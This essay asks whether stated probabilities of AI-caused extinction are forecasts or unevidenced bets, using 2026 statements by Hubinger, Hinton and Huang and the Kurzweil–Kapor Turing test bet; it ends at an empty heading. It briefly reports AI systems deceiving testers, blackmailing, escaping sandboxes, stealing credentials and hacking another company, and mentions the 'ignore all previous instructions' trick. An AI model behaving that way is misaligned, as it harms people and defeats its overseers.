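# Is a stated probability of human extinction from AI a forecast or a bet without evidence?

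## What someone claims in giving a probability of extinction

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who build AI and people who study its dangers have exchanged these figures for years, mostly with one another. The figures range from practically zero to 99.99%, and the event and the deadline vary by speaker. Some listeners treat a p(doom) as a forecast, meaning a probability for a defined event by a defined date, offered as an estimate that evidence supports and can change. Others treat it as a bet without evidence, a number somebody picked because it felt right. A reader has to know what the speaker claimed before agreeing with either group. Working out the claim was already hard when p(doom) became public news in September 2026.

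### The episode of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, for three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, AI that outperforms even the most capable humans. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Coxon wrote that the builders of AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. That is a claim about what other people believe could happen, and Coxon gave no probability.

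A day later, Evan Hubinger gave a number. He leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and stayed at the company. He agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". In the same post, which CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes, he admitted that the company has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the figure was his own and not Anthropic's. Hubinger later added that he considers the risk from today's models low.

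On the BBC's *Newsnight* that same Wednesday, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, whether he too saw a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports that 10% seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, but according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

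Some journalists combined the two posts. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, joins Hubinger's figure to Coxon's deadline and attributes the result to Coxon, although the article credits Hubinger. *“AI教父”辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026), from the Chinese news portal ifeng, also attributes the figure to Coxon. The summary of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to Anthropic's "AI safety researchers" and sets the deadline at the end of "this decade", while the article itself names Hubinger and says "the next decade". The wrong deadline is a more serious error than the wrong name because it changes the claim considerably.

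### Event, deadline and condition

If the risk of extinction is 10% over ten years and the yearly risk, r, is constant, humanity survives the ten years with probability (1 − r)^10. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. At that rate, the risk between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is about 4.4%. A headline writer who moves the whole 10% forward to 2030 more than doubles the implied yearly risk, to about 2.4%.

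Hinton's own figure can be converted in the same way. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity as 10% to 20% over "the coming decades". If that means thirty years, the yearly risk is between 0.35% and 0.74%. The 10% within a decade that he accepted on *Newsnight* implies a higher yearly risk than either.

A constant rate is only a common scale for comparing estimates, and Hubinger, for one, does not think the risk is constant. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so on his view the risk is low now and jumps if such systems arrive. A risk that changes over time also narrows the well-known dispute between Hinton and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang holds that there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030,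 according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026), but a person could accept that and still give a 10% chance of extinction by 2036.

Stated probabilities also refer to different events. Hubinger means the death of all humans. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction or an outcome that billions of people survive. Constantin reports Hinton's 10–20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, while Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports the same figure as the chance of "societal collapse". Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance must give collapse at least 10%, but someone who gives collapse 10% can give extinction less, because a society can collapse and leave most of its members alive.

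In this report, extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 survivors. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, as in the forecasting studies. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment under machines.

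A probability of extinction often depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares put theirs in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are nearly certain of extinction if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the week of Coxon's resignation, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and then "most people could die". Hinton, Hubinger, Amodei and Yudkowsky also attach their numbers to different claims, although IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* calls them "different numbers on the same claim".

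Multiplying a conditional probability by the probability of its condition gives an unconditional one. For example, one person might think there is a 12% chance that anyone builds superintelligence within the decade, and a 90% chance that it promptly kills everyone if they do. Another might think there is a 90% chance that someone builds it and a 12% chance that it then kills everyone. Both arrive at 10.8%, though they disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. (Strictly, the chance of extinction by AI without superintelligence should be added, but it is left out here for simplicity.) If they learned that somebody was certain to build superintelligence within the decade, the first person's figure would rise to 90%, while the second's would rise only to 12%. A breakthrough in alignment could lower either figure, but it would also overturn the first person's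 belief that superintelligence would very likely kill everyone.

### What a subjective probability is

Suppose an estate agent tells a seller there is a 10% chance the buyer will pull out. The 10% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes something. The agent may have based it on last year's agreed sales in the town, one in ten of which fell through. Those sales are her reference class, the past cases she treats as similar enough to supply a starting frequency. But this buyer must sell his own flat first, so she could instead have used only sales to buyers in that position, of which perhaps three in ten fell through. No formula determines which class is right, and using the second would triple her estimate.

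The seller's own sale will either go through or fail, so it can't show whether the agent's 10% was right. He can look at all the sales she gave a 10% chance of failing and count how many failed. If about one in ten did, and her other percentages are about as accurate, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

An event that can happen only once can have a probability if probability means something other than frequency in a long series. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked out the subjective reading of probability in the 1920s and 1930s, tied a person's probabilities to her choices. Suppose an estate agent can choose between a prize if the buyer pulls out of a sale and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn that holds 10 red balls and 90 white ones. If she has no preference, her probability that the buyer will pull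 out is 10%. The sale doesn't have to be repeatable for this to work. Extinction can have a subjective probability in the same way, though a prize that pays out on extinction raises difficulties of its own.

The rules of probability require someone who assigns 10% to an event to assign 90% to its not happening, and they impose similar constraints on more complicated beliefs, but they do not favour 10% over any other figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* includes an estimate from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, who has put p(doom) at 99.99%. That figure is as consistent with the rules as Hubinger's, and so is one in a million. The estate agent's 10% is better founded than a stranger's because she has past sales and a history of judgments to draw on. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and Hinton thinks nobody can estimate its probability because people have never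 before made beings that may soon be smarter than themselves.

Hinton's view that nobody can estimate the risk would be consistent with his view that 1% is foolish if he holds an imprecise probability, a range instead of a single number, with a lower end above 1%. But that lower end needs a reason just as a single number would. Sceptics' claims about the risk need reasons too. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, says that any guess about p(doom) is a wild one, but also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

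### Stake and evidence

Asking whether a p(doom) is a forecast or a bet combines two separate questions: whether the speaker has staked anything on the outcome, and whether evidence supports the number. A bet here means an agreement that moves money according to how a defined question turns out, and it may or may not rest on evidence. All four combinations of stake and evidence are common in ordinary life.

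| | Evidence supports the number | Little or no evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Money rides on the outcome** | An insurer prices a motor policy from its claims records | A racegoer puts £20 on a horse because she likes its name |
| **No money rides on it** | A weather service gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow | A man who has seen no football all season gives Arsenal a 40% chance of the Champions League |

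Hubinger's post belongs in the bottom row because no money changes hands on it. The 2002 wager between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing test belongs in the top row. The dispute is over which column the post belongs in, and calling it a bet doesn't settle that.

Speakers' motives were much discussed, but they do not settle the question either. Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Coxon had already denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. On the other side, Hinton has suggested that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. Such an interest is a reason to wonder whether a speaker is sincere, but neither the interest nor the speaker's sincerity determines whether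 the number is well founded.

Hubinger's reasons were that self-improvement is happening faster than he and his colleagues expected and that alignment for superintelligence is unsolved. Financial Express describes experiments in which Anthropic's models deceived their testers, resorted to blackmail in a simulated office and, in one case, broke out of a simulated sandbox and stole credentials. This evidence supports the belief that the danger is real and has grown, but it is much harder to see how it supports 10% over 2% or 40%. People arguing publicly about p(doom) regularly present evidence that the risk exists as though it were evidence for a particular size of risk.

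### The tests for a forecast

A stated probability can be more or less of a forecast, depending on how well it meets three tests. First, the speaker should name an event and a date, so that people who disagree now could later agree on who was right. Second, the speaker should explain where the number came from in enough detail for a listener to see which findings would raise or lower it. Third, the speaker or the method should have a record on similar questions that outsiders can check.

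The demand for an event and a date comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many professional forecasters were too vague for anyone to hold them to account. In the *Financial Times* of 23 September 2026, the columnist Tim Harford gives the example of a pundit who declares that Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis, without saying how bad it must be or how soon it must come. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Because nobody would be left to check such a forecast, Tetlock's newer work includes questions about much smaller losses from AI, down to a thousand lives.

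By these standards Hubinger does well on the event and the date. "All humans" and "the next decade" are clearer than most of what public figures say about AI, although ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%. He does poorly on derivation. His post gives reasons for concern but doesn't show how they lead to a figure, so a reader can't tell what news in 2027 should lower it to 5%. Hinton does worse on derivation and acknowledged the problem in August, when he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He has also changed the date. On *Newsnight* he said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. A forecaster should revise when the evidence changes, but ifeng's report notes that he did not explain this revision.

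Huang attacked Hinton's forecasting record on Ezra Klein's podcast in September, saying "All of his predictions have been wrong", and he called the record of AI doomers in general "horrible". Hinton replied in October, as Constantin reports it, that AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves had sounded like fantasy not long before, and now "it's all happened". He could point to a recent case, since in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Neither man provided a record in the sense of the test, which requires a list of everything the person predicted, with the probabilities given at the time and the outcomes. A couple of remembered hits or misses can support almost anyone. Huang also called Hinton's 10% "not grounded on science" but did not hold his own near-zero figure to that standard.

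### What predictions are for

Harford asks what p(doom) figures are meant to achieve, and he doubts that the aim is always accuracy. He suggests that people make predictions as small talk, because a view on who will win the Champions League sounds cleverer than a remark about the weather. People also make predictions to attract attention, as AI companies have certainly done, drawing it away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Others want to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster, used a theory derived from Newton that did not work especially well, but he prospered by advertising the forecasts that came true. His example shows why forecasters should be judged on their complete records. Harford also retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about an astrologer whom Louis XI of France meant to execute. When asked to predict his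 own death, the astrologer gave the king a reason to spare him by saying that he would die three days before the king.

Some predictions are meant to help people decide, and they work when there is plenty of data, as with weather or traffic. Harford thinks that even for these, accuracy may not be enough. He takes an example from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, who met strategists at a maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but had never seriously asked what kind of machine would supply it. Their forecast might have been perfect, but it would not have helped them foresee laptops and games consoles. A single p(doom) has the same defect, because it combines the risk of a terrorist using AI to design a virus with the risk of an AI system resisting shutdown, and a government would prepare for the two quite differently. Harford ends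 by asking whether the ritual exchange of such numbers is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

A post on Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, made the complaint more bluntly, likening the practice to a late-night session in a student dormitory. It argues that the insiders have no framework for assigning such probabilities and, following the AI critic Gary Marcus, that most of them know very little about the fields from which an extinction would have to come. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more careful critique of the numbers.) Still, the post says that where the speakers seem to be in good faith, outsiders can learn from their warnings that companies are rapidly advancing a technology that often does things its makers did not intend.

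This is close to Hinton's own defence. He told the *Guardian* in October that he was not predicting anything specific. He said that you would not get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*). Taken this way, the 10% is a warning, and showing that nobody measured the number does not refute it. How much weight the warning deserves depends on what the speaker can see. People inside the laboratories see results before the public does, and Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But people who already feared AI are more likely than others to take jobs in AI safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

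The bus comparison also shows the limits of this defence. The passenger doesn't need an accurate figure, because waiting for the next bus takes only a few minutes, so nobody would board at a 10% risk and hardly anybody would at 2%. Huang and Hinton disagree about what the world would lose by holding back AI. If the loss would be large, it matters a great deal whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%, and we can't learn that from a number chosen to convey seriousness.

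## How the Kurzweil–Kapor bet made a disagreement testable

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor disagreed about machine intelligence as flatly as Hinton and Huang disagree about extinction today, but they agreed in writing on what would show that one of them was wrong. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet that none would. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which.

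Their bet was one of the first on Long Bets, which Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly set up because people who make grand predictions rarely have to answer for them. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) presented the opening wagers in *Wired*. Several of the bettors staked $1,000, while Kurzweil and Kapor put up $10,000 each. According to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, their $20,000 was the largest bet on the site until Warren Buffett made his. The public record, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), lists Kapor as the predictor ("By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing test") and Kurzweil as the challenger. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

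The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit, holds the stakes and sets the terms in *The Rules of Long Bets*. The money counts as a donation from the start, so neither man can get it back. The foundation invests it and keeps half of the growth to pay for the service. If both bettors are alive at the end and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise, the foundation decides. Each bettor must publish his reasons when making the bet.

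Odds on Long Bets are always even, so the bet does not show how confident either man was. Kurzweil could have accepted the same terms whether he was 51% or 99% sure. The format would not work for the dispute over extinction, because at even odds Hubinger, who puts the risk at 10%, and Huang, who puts it near zero, would both bet on survival.

### The rules of the test

Turing left many details of his test open, including how long the judge may ask questions and how expert the judge should be. Kurzweil consulted Kapor and filled many of these gaps in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). He began with a committee of three: himself or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third member whom those two choose and who can represent a middle position. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints someone to represent the views in his published essay.

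The committee then picks three judges and three human foils, who compete with the computer to convince the judges that they are human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. The rules define a human as a biological person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines or genetic engineering beyond the level of 2001. The committee may find this definition hard to apply in 2029, because so many people now use AI to help them write. The computer may use any technology except biological neurons.

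Each of the three judges interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. All the candidates may invent a life history. At the end of a trial, the computer has to pass two tests. First, at least two judges must decide that it is human. Second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

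Suppose the judges give the computer ranks of 3, 2 and 2, for a median of 2. If one foil gets 4, 3 and 4, another gets 2, 4 and 1, and the last gets 1, 1 and 3, the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1. The computer ties with one foil and beats another, so it passes the ranking test even though no judge ranked it the most human.

Under the rules, the committee decides on the equipment, the instructions, the safeguards against cheating and the procedure for breaking deadlocks. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change the rules, but only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. If either man is unavailable, the committee can make such changes.

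Kurzweil's rules for the bet are careful, but they omit a detail that could decide it. They require at least three trials without specifying how many the computer must pass. If a computer imitated humans perfectly, the judges could only rank the candidates at random and call whichever one they put last a machine. The computer would then pass a single trial about 56% of the time. Assuming the trials are independent, it would succeed in 18% of three-trial sessions if the committee required it to pass all three, 59% if two passes were enough, and 92% if one was enough. Kurzweil has an advantage because he can call for sessions before 2029 if he pays for them, and he needs only one success before the end of that year.

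### The two arguments

Kapor (2002) argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* that people have bodies, deal constantly with the world around them, and have emotions that shape what they are able to think. He thought a computer could not have human experiences because it has no body, senses or feelings, and he expected a smart judge to expose it by asking about them. He also argued that a machine could not learn most of what people know about physical and emotional experience by scanning books, because people never write it down. Kapor allowed that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy*, because these rely on recalling facts. He was also wary of the field's record, because expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, had set off an investment boom in the 1980s and then a bust.

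Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. He estimated that a human brain performs 20 million billion operations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. He expected conventional silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020. For the software, he expected engineers to copy the brain's methods. He wrote that scientists had already reverse-engineered two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that within 20 to 25 years they would be able to send scanners the size of blood cells through its capillaries to map its connections. He expected that the finished system would then need an education, which it could speed up by reading all human literature and millions of websites.

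In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agreed that expert systems had failed and said that future machines would recognise patterns, as brains do, instead of following rules. He thought Kapor's most compelling point was that most experience is not book learning. He answered that AI systems would have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people directly.

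Later evidence could therefore test both men's arguments. Kapor's argument about unwritten knowledge would be much weaker if a machine that learned mostly from text could talk convincingly about grief or swimming, and Kurzweil's would be much weaker if computing power stopped growing. Like the insurer's motor policy, the bet had both money and evidence behind it, though the evidence in 2002 left plenty of room for two informed people to disagree.

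### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

The best-known experiment is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 284 people, some of them psychology undergraduates in San Diego and the rest paid participants from the website Prolific. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then said which was the human. Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

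Those two high scores came with a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With only a short instruction to convince the interrogator, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and LLaMa 38%. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that *PNAS* has since published the study. *Who are you?* (2026) also stresses how much the results depend on the prompt, and it corrects the common mistake of treating Turing's prediction as the standard for passing. He predicted that in about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

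Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They ran 37 games in New Zealand with GPT-4-Turbo, and only one interrogator mistook it for the human. They suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. But GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra time or the weaker model caused the different result.

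Temtsin and colleagues describe a replication that provides a better comparison. Jones and Bergen extended the games to 15 minutes and again recruited through Prolific. LLaMa, with its persona, had won 65% of its five-minute games against Prolific participants, and it won 56% of the longer ones. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model, won 59%. Tripling the time seems to have helped the interrogators somewhat, but not enough for them to identify the human reliably.

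| | Time for questions | Set-up | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bet | Two hours with each candidate | Three judges, three foils, one computer | Must convince two of three judges and pass the ranking test |
| Jones and Bergen | Five minutes, shared between two candidates | One person, one machine; 1,023 games | 73% for GPT-4.5 with a persona |
| The longer replication | 15 minutes, shared between two candidates | One person, one machine; 396 games | 59% for GPT-5 with a persona |
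| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit | One person, one machine; 37 games | One win in 37 for GPT-4-Turbo |

Machines also do well outside English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges in Finland reached the right verdict in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, and could not decide in the other three. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but the model met the standard they had registered in advance.

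None of this satisfies the bet's 2002 terms, because a university's experiment isn't a session called under the bet's rules, however good the result. A judge in the bet also spends two hours with each candidate, 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's interrogators spent on a whole game, and the committee can choose judges who know how language models fail. The most successful interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games said something bizarre to see what would happen or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators thought to do this, but an expert with two hours would.

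### Which reasons have held up

The evidence so far counts against Kapor's argument about experience, at least for short conversations. About half of Jones and Bergen's games included questions about the candidates' opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, where he expected a machine to fail. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. A system without a body had learned enough from text to get through five minutes of these questions.

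Kapor's position looks stronger when the systems have to speak. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and listeners judged the best of them human 37.8% of the time in English, against 86.7% for real speakers. The bet uses only text, so this result isn't evidence about it, but it suggests that much of what people recognise as human is missing from a typed message.

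Kurzweil was right that computing power would keep growing, and the fastest supercomputers passed his figure for the brain in the early 2010s. He was wrong about the software. Language models learn from the statistics of text and from feedback on their answers, which is closer to his passing remark about reading all human literature than to his prediction that engineers would copy the brain region by region. Nobody has sent scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries, as he also expected. He claimed too that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. Five-minute games can't settle that claim, but the bet's long interviews would test it better than they would test any other part of his case.

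If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the result but partly wrong about the reasons, and a list of his hits and misses would show only that he got the result right. To address this, the Long Now Foundation promises a public examination of the original arguments when a bet ends. Anyone who publishes a p(doom) with reasons should expect those reasons to be examined too. An AI disaster in 2030 would not vindicate someone whose predicted mechanism played no part in it.

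### Where the bet stands

By late 2026 there was no public record of an official session or of a concession by either man. In 2014, organisers in Britain announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. The foundation asked on Twitter whether this settled the bet, and Kapor answered, "Not at all." *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was also unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims. Without agreed rules, he might have been tempted to accept the announcement, since he stood to win $20,000 for his foundation. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that in 2026 he still gave 2029 as the date and thought it might prove conservative.

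Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil but disagree about how far. Barnett's (2020) question about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. A few weeks later, two questions on much the same event, listed in *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52% and 55% on Manifold, where people trade with play money. Another Manifold question, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which resolves yes only if the foundation announces that he won, had been at 60% that July. Some of the gap may come from differences between the groups of forecasters, and some from doubts about whether anybody will organise 72 hours of interviews. Since forecasts can differ by 30 points on an event with several pages of rules, it is not surprising that estimates of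 extinction, which usually have no rules, differ by more.

Kapor could also win even if a machine matched human intelligence. Suppose a company builds a system as intelligent as any person and trains it to admit that it is an AI whenever anyone asks. That system would fail the test, because the question would be bound to come up in two hours of interviews. Interrogators asked it directly in 19% of Jones and Bergen's games. Rao quotes Jones calling the test a "game about lying for the models". Kurzweil recognized in 2002 that a machine would need a fictional human past to pass, and that defending a fictional past is harder than remembering a real one. A machine can also fail by knowing too much. Interrogators were more often right when they based their verdict on a candidate's ignorance of something any AI should know.

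The bet is worded clearly enough to produce a winner, but he may not be the one who was right about machine intelligence. Researchers have largely stopped using the Turing test as a formal benchmark, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge. Kapor and Kurzweil could not have known in 2002 that this would happen before their deadline. A definition of human extinction from AI written in 2026 could become outdated just as quickly.

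### Resolution criteria for extinction

Resolution criteria are the written rules by which people declare a forecast or bet right or wrong. "More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years" has none. A version that stays close to Hubinger's post of 9 September 2026 might read:

> At the end of 9 September 2036, fewer than 5,000 biological humans are alive anywhere, and most of the rest died because AI systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for those systems. Deaths also count if people used AI to kill and could not have succeeded without it. The stated probability is 12%, allowing for whatever governments and laboratories do in the meantime.

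The threshold of 5,000 comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament. It prevents a dispute over whether humanity is extinct if a submarine crew or a research station outlives everyone else by a month. It also makes the event slightly more likely than the death of everyone, so a speaker who means the latter should say so. The word "biological" is there for the same reason that Kurzweil defined a human in 2002. Without it, somebody could argue that humanity survives as software.

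A full date matters because short phrases about time are ambiguous. "By 2029" could mean before 2029 begins, so Kurzweil and Kapor had to specify the end of the year. "The next decade" could mean the ten years after the post or the 2030s, and the second reading would add more than three years of risk.

Cause is the hardest part to define. A superintelligent system that kills people to stop them switching it off clearly counts. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus counts under the second sentence of the draft, but only if he could not have done it without the chatbot, which a committee might debate for years. A nuclear war between two countries competing for AI chips would not count, although some people would blame AI for it. Hubinger worries mainly about superintelligence, so he might remove the terrorist case, which would lower his probability or leave it unchanged. Someone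 more afraid of engineered viruses would keep that case, and it might account for most of her total.

The draft names no judge. The final outcome doesn't need one, because anybody alive on 10 September 2036 can confirm that humanity survived, and extinction would leave nobody to rule. A committee with members from both sides could still be useful before then for ruling on borderline cases, such as a pandemic of unknown origin that kills a third of the population.

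Settlement rules can also affect the stated probability. In September 2024, the Manifold page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed two questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity by about 2030. One stood at 7%, and the other, which was to be cancelled in 2027 whatever had happened by then, stood at 12%. Different traders may explain part of the difference.

### Whether the number allows for a response

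The last sentence of the draft settles something that speakers almost always leave out. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 20% if governments and laboratories carry on as they are (call this r₀) and 4% if they respond effectively (r₁). She gives an effective response a probability, a, of one half. Her unconditional risk is

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀ = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%.

She could truthfully tell one journalist 20%, another 12% and a third 4%, depending on how each put the question. Readers would think she had changed her mind. Two experts who agree on everything can seem to disagree if one gives the conditional figure and the other the unconditional one. Hubinger did not make clear which he meant in the sentence that newspapers quoted.

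The distinction also explains how a warning can lower the risk it states. The expert's 12% estimate was correct when she made it, but if it frightens legislators enough to raise the chance of an effective response from 50% to 80%, the risk falls to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20%, or 7.2%.

She could try to allow for this by announcing a number that will still be right after the public has reacted. Suppose the chance of an effective response is 50% if she keeps quiet and rises by three percentage points for every percentage point of risk she announces. The only figure that would still be correct after she published it is then about 8.1%. At that figure the chance of a response is about 74%, which brings the risk back to 8.1%. Nobody knows how strongly the public reacts to a p(doom), so no real speaker can do this calculation. But anybody who publishes a number to change policy should at least say whether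 it already accounts for the effect of that change.

Kurzweil's prediction may have encouraged a few engineers, but it gave nobody much reason to prevent a computer from passing the Turing test. Warnings about extinction, by contrast, are usually meant to prevent it. If people act on the warning and survive, the conditional 20% can never be checked, because the condition did not hold. The same thing happened with the millennium bug. Programmers spent years repairing computers that could not handle the year 2000, little went wrong on the day, and people still argue about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger was exaggerated.

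### What carries over from the bet

Hinton and Huang could copy much of what Kapor and Kurzweil did. They could write down the event, the date and the cause, publish their reasons alongside the terms, and appoint a committee with one member from each side to deal with wording that goes out of date. Kelly and the writer Kirkpatrick Sale bet $1,000 on whether civilisation would collapse by 2020, as Sale expected. They defined collapse as a global currency crash, serious war between rich and poor, and environmental ruin across whole continents. Writing in Baer and colleagues' feature, Kelly recalled that the bet had forced both of them to refine beliefs they held strongly.

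Somebody would still be around to judge even that gloomy bet. If the pessimist wins a bet on extinction, nobody is left to judge it and no charity is left to receive the money, so the payout gives the two sides little reason to be honest.

The extinction debate also lacks precursors, smaller and earlier events that both sides accept as evidence. Kapor settled some of this in advance for his bet with Kurzweil. He wrote in 2002 that winning *Jeopardy* would not require the kind of intelligence he had in mind, so when IBM's Watson won it in 2011, nobody could fairly use it against him. But a short conversation with a language model could count against his claim about unwritten knowledge.

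Hinton and Huang have no such agreement, so July's rogue agents did not settle their dispute. Each man could write down now how likely he thinks it is that an AI system, acting against its operators' wishes, will kill a thousand people by 2030, and how much such an event would change his estimate of the probability of extinction. If Hinton would go from 10% to 30% and Huang would stay near zero, they would know in advance that their real disagreement is over whether small disasters lead to large ones, even though the event would not bring their estimates closer together.

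## What a bet on extinction can and cannot reveal

Ramsey and de Finetti thought a bet could measure a belief. On their account, a person's probability for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. If the organiser of a village fête would buy or sell for £30 a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, her probability of rain is 30%. A listener who doubts a p(doom) could likewise ask the speaker to bet.

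### Prices and Dutch books

Suppose £40 is the organiser's price for buying or selling a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, and £70 is her price for one that pays £100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for £110. Exactly one pays out, so she loses £10 whatever the weather. If her prices were £30 and £60, he would buy both from her for £90, and she would owe him £100. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by her own prices but together certain to lose her money. She is safe only if the two prices add up to £100. This is the betting argument for the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

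Ramsey knew that betting prices measure belief only roughly, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. He therefore built his theory on propositions he called ethically neutral, such as the result of a coin toss, where the person does not care in itself whether the proposition is true. People care a great deal whether humanity goes extinct, so that proposition is far from ethically neutral.

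### Money that nobody can spend

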